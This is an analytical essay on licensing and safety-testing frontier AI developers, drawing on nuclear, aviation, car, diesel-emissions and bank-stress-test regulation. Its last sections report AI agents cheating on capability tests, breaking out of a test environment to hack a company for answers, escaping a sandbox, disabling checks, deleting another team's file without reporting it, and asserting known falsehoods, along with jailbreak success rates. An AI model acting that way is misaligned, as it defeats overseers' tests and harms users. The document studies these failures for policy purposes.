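Licensing worked best where there were few firms to watch. The NRC can keep inspectors at every plant, while the DEA hardly looked at most of its registrants. Licensing also worked better where the risk was measurable, for example by the chance of core damage or a bank's capital. Measurement doesn't catch everything. MCAS's reliance on a single sensor on the MAX was a simple engineering fault, but Boeing never treated MCAS as critical to safety in its analysis.

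Inspectors must also know enough to question what a company tells them. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note on steamboats, food and early cars, argues that regulation of new technologies has succeeded only with technical expertise and central oversight. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) ranked American agencies by the share of staff with doctorates. The Federal Reserve was in the 99th percentile, the NRC in the 88th and the FDIC in the 79th. Expertise is not enough, however, since the Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

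The same ranking put the NRC only in the 48th percentile for fines against large companies, compared with the 94th for the OCC. That could mean that nuclear operators obey the rules or that the NRC is lenient, and the number of fines doesn't show which explanation is right.

The last condition is a believable threat to withdraw the licence, and it can conflict with the first. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the faulty sensor. The FAA could hardly do the same to Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners. In 2015, Boeing had agreed to pay the FAA $12 million to settle a series of violations, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits over the roughly five years of the violations exceeded $80 billion.

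The FAA's 2024 cap on Boeing's production was a better threat. It reduced Boeing's revenue every month without putting the company out of business or grounding its customers' fleets, and the FAA could relax it in steps as the factory improved. Boeing therefore had good reason to believe the cap would stay until the inspectors were satisfied.

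## Licensing AI developers

A developer licence is permission for a company to build frontier models. It covers the company's whole operation, whereas product approval covers one model at a time. A company without a licence could not lawfully start a large training run, and one that lost its licence would have to stop building frontier models, even if nobody had found a fault in its latest one. The United States has no such licence, but companies, researchers and senators have proposed several versions since 2023.

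Most licence conditions would concern how the company operates. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggests that a licence could require a developer to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes further requirements without endorsing any particular set. A moderate regime might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. The strictest would copy nuclear regulation, with continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators. Lawmakers could also borrow the "fit and proper" test that bank regulators apply to managers. The AI proposal closest to this test is the Warren–Graham bill of 2023, which, as Guha and colleagues describe it, would require top executives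 to certify each year that their company had complied.

If inspectors found that hundreds of employees at a licensed company could copy the model weights onto a laptop, the authority could forbid the next training run until the company fixed the problem. Customers could keep using the existing models in the meantime. Like the FAA's cap on Boeing's production, this would be a more believable threat than revoking the licence.

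Controls on research before there is a product to sell are unusual but not new. Anderljung and colleagues give two American examples. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

### The calls for licences in 2023

Some of the earliest calls for licensing came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the company supported risk assessments before release as part of "licensing requirements", according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for AI. Microsoft wanted licences both for large models and for the data centres that host them. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also told senators that "we need a licensing regime". That September, Senators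 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced models and could audit applicants. Licences would require developers to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents.

Most of these proposals did not clearly distinguish licensing a company from licensing a model. Anderljung and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed one, mention in a footnote that a state could "license either the activity or the entity". Their licence to develop a model is close to a company licence, unlike their licence to deploy one. They argue for a development licence because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because companies use models internally, or try them on small groups, long before the public sees them.

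They did not want licensing straight away because they thought it would burden developers of 2023's systems more than the danger justified. They wanted to wait until the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for regulating primarily the company, rather than the model, in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a model's safety depends on continuous monitoring and on the systems around it. Regulators can examine each drug once, they say, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail.

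The best support for this view is that testing a model would not reveal some dangers. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky launch. Models can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a company might have a highly capable agent that lacks information about making pathogens, and a weaker model that can provide it.

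A company-based rule also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and update their models, and Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be before the developer has to reapply for a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial jump in capability. Officials would still have to define "substantial", but a company could not avoid a review by calling a new model an update.

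None of this requires a licence, and the same paper says that company-based regulation could consist only of disclosure. Its authors disagree somewhat about how strict the regulation should be. They make a strong case for supervising companies but leave open whether companies should need permission to operate.

### Positions in 2026

OpenAI has since moved away from supporting mandatory permission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that in June 2026 Altman urged Congress to reject mandatory government approval of models before release and instead fund more testing at the Commerce Department. By September he was welcoming a federal framework of "consistent safety requirements". Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any training run it expects to increase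 capability significantly. A licence could require these safety cases and have someone outside the company judge them.

Anthropic has moved the other way. In 2025 it supported only transparency laws because, its chief executive Dario Amodei explains, rules written too early might impose pointless duties and miss the real risks. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that such laws were no longer enough and that the government should block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's proposal was modeled on aviation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the four subjects of the proposal's mandatory tests: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

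The draft bill that Anthropic then took to Congress would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei went further in a new essay on 30 November. He proposed letting the government block training and internal use as well as releases, and giving outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to a developer's safety work.

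These evaluators would do much the same job as the NRC's resident inspectors. But Amodei's plan would license only the testing organisations. A developer could carry on unless the government stepped in, whereas a developer licence would require it to wait for permission.

The October draft also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This condition bars paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator could still be lenient with a developer to win next year's contract. Boeing's experience shows how much can go unreported when a company pays the people who check it.

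*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Congress has nevertheless taken up parts of the company-based approach. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, sets duties that depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval of each advanced model.

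### The argument for a licence

The case for licensing developers depends on four claims: AI could do severe harm, nobody could repair that harm afterwards, only a few companies could cause it, and a regulator can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one.

In 2023 there were good reasons to doubt the claim about severe harm. Guha and colleagues compared the alarm with a panic over synthetic biology in 2010, when people feared that hobbyists would create plagues. Most hobbyists turned out to be still learning the basics. Guha and colleagues also examined a widely reported exercise in which chatbots helped students without scientific training plan a pandemic, and found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argued that if laboratories and their suppliers are the real bottleneck, the state should control those.

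The right test, as Anderljung and colleagues put it, is whether a model significantly increases the risk beyond what people could pose without it. The evidence that models do so is now much stronger, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks. Controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers are still worth having, but they don't reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

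A developer can repair some harms, for example by withdrawing a faulty model from its own servers and compensating the customers. But it cannot recall stolen weights. It also cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, which is Shavell's argument for regulating before harm occurs.

Licensing raises a free-speech objection because it acts in advance. American courts accept many penalties for harmful speech after the fact, but they are very suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, an appeals panel ruled in 1999 that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion. A developer could argue that publishing model weights is also speech.

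Supporters can reply that a company licence governs conduct, such as guarding the weights and reporting accidents, and need not involve examining a model's output. This is a good defence of the security rules, but a much weaker one if the licence forbids a company to publish its weights. Nobody knows how the courts would treat weights, which are a file of billions of numbers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, so the claim about numbers is plausible for now. The small number also makes licensing attractive to those companies. Guha and colleagues warn that costly licences would protect incumbents, and point to the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $985 million. Licensing can also let an industry control its own regulator, as dentists did on North Carolina's dental board.

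A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. But the heaviest relative burden would fall on a company just above the threshold, which may be the most likely new rival to the leaders. If complying with a licence cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget and 0.2 percent of a $10 billion one.

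The claim about the regulator's judgement is the weakest of the four. Regulators have no number for an AI developer comparable to a bank's capital or a reactor's chance of core damage. Guha and colleagues add that a crash test can imitate real car crashes, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the regulatory framework OpenAI published in June 2026 gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess developers.

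Licensing companies can avoid part of this problem because regulators would have easier questions to answer, such as who can access the model weights, whether the head of safety can stop a launch, and whether the company reported last year's incidents. Competent inspectors could check all of these today, if the government could hire enough of them. But good answers show only that a company is diligent, so licensing would probably catch a careless developer but miss a careful one that was wrong about its model. Guha and colleagues also suggest regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies and officials learn about a new product before the full rules apply.

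Vague standards would also make it easier for officials to refuse a licence for political reasons. Anderljung and colleagues accept that this power has "real potential for abuse". In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). To guard against abuse, Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process", which could include written reasons, deadlines and an appeal to the courts.

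The GPT-5.6 episode supports both sides of the licensing debate. Officials chose who could use the model even though no licensing statute existed, so rejecting licences will not keep politics out of such decisions. A good statute might even limit officials' discretion. But a refused licence would threaten the whole company instead of one release, so protections against political interference would matter more under licensing than under the arrangements of 2026.

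### How a compute threshold loses its grip

A licensing law must also define which companies need a licence. Many proposals base this on training compute, which engineers estimate as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The factor is 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

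For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

- 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a model takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, just above the 10^25 line at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third each year, an equally capable model would fall below the line after two months. It would need 4 × 10^24 operations after one year and about 1.3 × 10^24 after two.

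Tripling is close to a measured rate. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

| Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same ability after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.5 × 10^24 |
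| 5 months | 5.3 times | 4.3 × 10^23 |

Even at the slowest rate, the model would fall far below 10^25. The data ended in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so the current rate may well be higher. If it were ten times a year, the figure after two years would be 1.2 × 10^23.

The formula also leaves out compute used after training, which is a growing part of what makes models capable. A reasoning model does better when it has more time to work on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months later, and think it unlikely that the mini models reached 10^26 operations. A law would also have to say whether training compute includes failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data, and companies near the line would prefer whichever answer kept them below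 it.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but it could then cover universities and small firms. At $2 per chip-hour and the effective chip speed used earlier, the original run costs about $17 million. With efficiency tripling each year, an equivalent run would cost about $1.9 million two years later. Guha and colleagues warn that the number of applications could overwhelm the licensing authority.

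Money offers other ways to draw the line:

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations, in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Known before training starts | The same ability needs less each year |
| Training cost | $100 million, added to SB 1047 by amendment | Drops cheap runs as compute prices fall | Efficient developers stay below it |
| Research spending | $1 billion a year, suggested by Ball and Ramakrishnan | Covers all of a company's models and methods | Misses cheap copies of earlier advances |
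| Revenue | $500 million a year, used with a compute test in California's SB 53 | Companies already keep the accounts | Misses a developer with little to sell |

Research spending is the best basis for deciding which companies need a licence. A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year on research would still need one even if its next model used a ninth of the compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording also covers a company that plans to spend $1 billion in the current year, so officials would not have to wait for last year's accounts. Revenue is a worse guide to danger, since OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

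A company could try to divide its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and bank regulators already deal with this tactic by treating companies under common control as one, and it would be hard to hide because there are so few frontier developers. A law could also apply to any company that exceeds either a spending threshold or a compute threshold, which would cover a newcomer that put most of its money into one huge training run.

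Spending thresholds do not cover a small group that can reproduce a dangerous ability cheaply. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that costs $1 billion to create today will cost $10 million in a little over four years, or in two years if efficiency improves tenfold annually. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem. They think company regulation would still be needed at the frontier, and they would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

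## Safety tests for cars, engines and banks

A safety test, unlike a licence, covers a product or, in banking, a balance sheet. Officials who approve drugs judge the evidence from clinical trials, but tests of cars, diesel engines and banks leave much less to judgement because the regulator sets a pass mark in advance. These tests protect the public only to the extent that they resemble the real danger.

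### Cars that their makers certify

An American carmaker decides for itself whether its cars are legal to sell. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for brakes, seat belts, roofs and much else, but it does not certify vehicles, according to its *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025). The maker must take "reasonable care" in certifying that the car complies, and it attaches a permanent label to the door frame saying so. It doesn't have to use NHTSA's test procedures. Those govern the agency's own testing, and a maker may certify a car that could not be tested under them (NHTSA, 2020).

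NHTSA checks cars after they go on sale. It buys new cars from ordinary dealers, so makers can't supply specially prepared ones, and sends them to independent laboratories. If a car fails, the maker can examine it and question the laboratory's staff. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, an agency engineer then reviews the data, and the agency may tell the maker that a recall is in order. If the maker refuses, officials can hold a public hearing and rule that the car breaks the standard. A maker that discovers a safety defect itself has five working days to report it. Either way, the maker must tell owners and usually repair the cars free. Fines can reach $27,168 per violation.

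The checks are weaker than this procedure suggests. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that NHTSA had no standard procedure or training for reviewing its laboratories' test reports. The agency had also missed the 120-day deadline for 87.5 percent of the petitions it received between March 2016 and December 2020 to change or add standards. Recalls leave many cars unrepaired. The Congressional Research Service (2020) gives a completion rate of 67 percent for 2010 to 2014.

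In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A designated laboratory tests the vehicle against set requirements, and approval in one EU country is valid in all of them. The maker chooses the country and pays the laboratory. Officials check that the vehicle meets the requirements but don't judge whether its benefits justify its risks.

### What standards and ratings did to deaths

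NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the American standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. That overstates their effect, because carmakers often installed the equipment before a rule required it. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) separated equipment they attribute to the rules from equipment installed voluntarily. The first group cost $586 billion and produced benefits worth $10.9 trillion, or about $19 for each dollar spent, compared with about $14 for voluntary equipment. Most of these benefits are the value placed on avoiding death and injury. If only avoided economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work, are counted, all the equipment together still returned about $3.50 for each dollar.

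The split depends on guesses about what makers would have done without the rules, and NHTSA published both studies of its own work. But only an enormous error could turn a return of that size into a loss. Much of the gain also depended on people wearing seat belts, which accounted for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, according to an earlier count reported by The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Simons and colleagues did not include the cost of the campaigns that persuaded people to wear them.

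Crash ratings work on buyers. NHTSA began publishing them in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, started its own in 1995. A car with a poor rating is still legal, but its maker may lose sales. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that improvements made in response to the IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test they worked out how many more people would have died in a year if the share of cars rated "good" had never risen:

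- lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

The formula estimates the lives saved in a year from the number of deaths that year, the share of rated cars with a good rating that year and when the test began, and the reduction in the death rate in good-rated cars compared with all other rated cars. For belted people in side crashes, that reduction was 47 percent. If 1,000 of them died in a year when the share of good-rated cars had risen from 10 to 90 percent, the formula gives about 650 lives saved.

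The doubtful number is E, since people who buy good-rated cars may also drive more carefully. Schumacher and colleagues did not adjust for drivers' age or sex or for the weight of the car. Separating belted from unbelted occupants lowered their total from 52,937 to the published figure. Earlier IIHS studies did make such adjustments:

- Side crashes: drivers of good-rated cars were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, according to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011).
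- Frontal crashes: drivers of cars rated good in a newer test of the driver's front corner were only 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, as Teoh and Monfort (2023) found in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*.

*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in cars that were rated better on the original frontal test, though not in every group of vehicles. The case for the side test is strong, but the overall total is much less certain. NHTSA did not credit ratings with saving any lives after the first few years of its own programme. It had already counted the improvements under other headings, so the 48,352 should not be added to the 860,000.

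### The side nobody tested

By 2012, nearly every car earned a good rating in the IIHS frontal test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier. People were still dying in frontal crashes, many in collisions that missed the main front structure. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) describes the harder test that IIHS introduced in response, in which 25 percent of the width hits the barrier at the driver's front corner. Thirteen makers then altered 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating.

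IIHS later crashed seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side, into a barrier on the passenger's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, performed well enough for a good rating. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. Some of the cars looked the same on both sides even with their bumper covers removed, so an inspector could not have seen the difference. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), the institute itself had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that got improvements into more cars sooner.

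IIHS (2017) reported that several carmakers fitted better passenger airbags after it hinted that it might rate the passenger's side too. Its roof-strength test already kept carmakers from strengthening only one side. Mays, an editor at Cars.com, explained that IIHS chose at random which side of the roof to crush, so carmakers had to reinforce both.

### Volkswagen's diesels

Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect when they were being tested for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases in diesel exhaust that damage lungs and help form smog.

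American law requires a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a car's emissions, though not for its crash safety, before the car goes on sale. The EPA relied mainly on carmakers' own laboratory tests, in which the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds that the whole industry knows. Volkswagen's software detected these tests from the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road. This saved fuel and the exhaust-cleaning fluid that some of the cars used, and let Volkswagen avoid fitting more expensive equipment.

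The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, discovered the problem almost by accident. It wanted to see how diesel cars performed under America's strict limits, and expected them to do better than European ones. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, up a mountain road and, in one case, to Seattle and back. The university received about $69,387, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

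The results appear in Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*:

| Car | How it controlled NOx | Laboratory, as a multiple of the limit | Road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores NOx | About 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | Injected fluid (urea) | About 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
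| BMW X5 | Injected fluid (urea) | Not tested | 1 or less on most routes, about 10 on the mountain road |

The Jetta thus emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as it had in the laboratory. The engineers started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less, so cold engines could not explain the gap. The BMW usually met the limit on the road, so the road was a fair test. Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and confined their conclusions to them, but even one car that has low emissions only in the laboratory calls for an explanation.

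The laboratory that got the clean results belonged to California's air regulator, so an independent tester had measured real cars and still found nothing wrong. Carmakers also tested customers' cars, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year, but these routine checks found no problem either, for the same reason.

When regulators asked about the road results, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update, but California tested them again and found little improvement. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The EPA accused it of using illegal "defeat devices" in half a million American cars, according to the ICCT. About 11 million cars worldwide had them. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3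 billion in penalties, in addition to up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair cars and reduce pollution elsewhere.

Bishop (2021) measured exhaust from recalled cars as they drove past and found that NOx had fallen by 91 percent in those with the full repair (*On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group*).

European type approval had done no better than the American system. National authorities had approved the same family of engines, and about 8.5 million of the affected cars were in the EU. Since September 2017, new types of car sold there have also had to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable measuring equipment. The rules set limits on temperature, altitude and speed but don't fix the route. At first they allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, which was lenient but far below what the Jetta had emitted.

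The EU also reformed type approval in 2018. VDA, the German car industry's association, says the old procedure mainly tested prototypes, while countries must now also spot-check approved vehicles. The European Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. For half a million cars, the maximum would be €15 billion.

Cheating caused only part of the harm from excess diesel emissions. *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually* (Dawid, 2017) reports on a study that linked about 38,000 deaths a year to diesel emissions above the permitted limits. The study covered lorries as well as cars, from many makers. When a test is inadequate, companies that pass it without cheating can do more harm than one that cheats.

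### Stress tests for banks

In a bank stress test, the supervisor describes a severe recession, for example one in which unemployment reaches 10 percent and house prices fall by a third. Statistical models estimate the bank's losses and income over about two years of that scenario, and the supervisor compares the capital the bank would have left with a legal minimum.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the scenario it loses $8 billion on loans and earns $2 billion, leaving $4 billion of capital, or 4 percent. The American minimum is 4.5 percent, so the bank is $500 million short. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used the result to set the bank's capital requirement for the following year. It adds the fall in the ratio (6 percentage points) and a year's planned dividends (say 0.5 points) to the minimum, which gives 11 percent. The bank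 has 10 percent, so it must raise $1 billion or accept limits on its dividends and bonuses.

The Federal Reserve ran the first big bank stress test in 2009, when investors did not know which banks were solvent. It tested 19 banks and announced that 10 needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the New York Fed, later studied how share prices reacted and found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Publishing bad results was safe because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately.

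European supervisors had no common fund to cover banks' shortfalls when they tested 91 banks in 2010. Seven failed, with a total shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July, but by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test scenario had left out a default by any European government, which was what investors feared. Publishing results therefore helps only if the test is credible, and supervisors will find it hard to run a credible test if nobody can cover the shortfalls they find.

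The other criticism is that banks learn to predict the test's results. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in 2015 that the losses the Federal Reserve projected for each bank in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those it projected in 2014. A bank that can predict its result can move into assets for which the model projects smaller losses, whether or not they are safer. Banks reply that the Federal Reserve can use a secret model to impose billions of dollars in requirements without letting them challenge the model's mistakes. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on each year's scenario. One of its governors, Michael Barr, opposed the plan.

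A stress test can prepare even an honest bank for the wrong crisis. The severe scenario in the 2022 test had interest rates near zero, which raises the value of bonds. Instead, rates rose sharply, and losses on bonds helped destroy Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but the scenario would not have exposed its main weakness anyway.

### What a good test needs

A test should measure a quantity closely tied to the harm. An engine emissions test does this by measuring grams of NOx, a pollutant people breathe. Crash-dummy readings only stand in for injuries, so someone has to check them against road deaths, as IIHS did. A bank's capital ratio is a looser proxy, since frightened depositors can bring down a bank that still meets the minimum.

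Test conditions must also resemble real use, which matters at least as much as who runs the test. California's laboratory had no reason to favour Volkswagen, but it repeated the conditions that the software was written to detect. Independence matters most in choosing what to measure. In *New rules?*, a study of British regulation for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) argue that regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of metrics, because regulated companies have conflicts of interest and may game the metrics.

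Surprise is harder to arrange fairly, because NHTSA must state its standards in objective terms and a company deserves to know what the law requires. The best compromise is to publish the requirement and vary the test. In the roof test that IIHS ran until 2022, a carmaker knew how strong the roof had to be but not which side IIHS would crush, so if it reinforced only one side it had a 50 percent chance of failing. Random choices work less well when the product can detect that it is being tested, whether it is a Volkswagen or an AI model. The tester then has to hide the test or measure the product in ordinary use.

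Finally, the penalty for cheating multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed what cheating saves. Suppose a maker saves $300 on each of 500,000 cars, or $150 million. If the chance of getting caught is 1 percent, the penalty has to exceed $15 billion to deter cheating, but at 50 percent it only has to exceed $300 million. Few companies could pay $15 billion, which is Shavell's problem again, so spending money on better detection will often achieve more than raising the fine.

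## Safety tests for AI models before release

No American regulator has set a pass mark for AI models, though regulators set them for cars, diesel engines and banks. Developers decide which tests to run before release and which results would stop the release. They usually publish the results in a system card, a long technical report that comes out with the model.

### What each kind of test can show

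A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. Testers often use a version without the usual refusals, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Success is good evidence that the danger is real, but failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since a better prompt, more computing time or an extra tool might have changed the result.

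A model can seem to have solved a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or the test environment, so even successful results need checking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). This spoiled the test, but the hack itself was strong evidence of the agents' hacking skills.

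In red teaming, people try to provoke harmful behaviour any way they can. They can find problems that no fixed list of questions would cover, but a few experts who find nothing in a week may have looked in the wrong places. One remedy is to use far more people. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the results of a contest held the month before, in which 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 participants succeeded against at least one model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for the most resistant model to 11.4 percent for the least.

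An uplift trial tests whether a model makes a real difference to a novice. Researchers give one group the model and the internet, another group only the internet, and compare the results. When Anthropic ran such a trial on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 63 percent and those without it about 25 percent, and Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards. But carrying out such a plan also takes laboratory skill, which the research group Active Site tested in another trial that summer. In that trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work resembling the steps for making a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. The models in both trials are now old, so neither result can settle how dangerous today's models are.

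In a safeguard test, testers assume that the model has a dangerous capability and check whether refusals and filters keep it from the wrong people. Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 2.9 percent chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological-weapons safeguards and a 6.2 percent chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt independently had a 2.9 percent chance, the attacker would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding within 24 attempts and about a 95 percent chance within 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails once will often fail again, though a persistent attacker also learns from failure. The risk from repeated attempts is one reason to combine safeguards with customer checks, which let a developer close an attacker's account before they have made many attempts and make it harder for them to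 open another.

The remaining kind, a test of conduct, needs no malicious user. The tester gives the model an ordinary task and checks whether it cheats, lies about its work or does things the user never allowed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from Gray Swan's tests. An agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

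### How Claude Mythos 5.1 was tested

In its own tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable in biology than its predecessor but still below the company's next risk level. Anthropic also monitored the model's conduct and reported in the system card that it found incidents, some involving disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it examined. It judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. It found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and no long-running deception. But Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

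An outside partner also found that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run a model, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity but still published it.

Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test its latest Claude model before release, and that the decision caused concern in the British government, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. AISI had worked with Anthropic before but had no legal power to insist on access.

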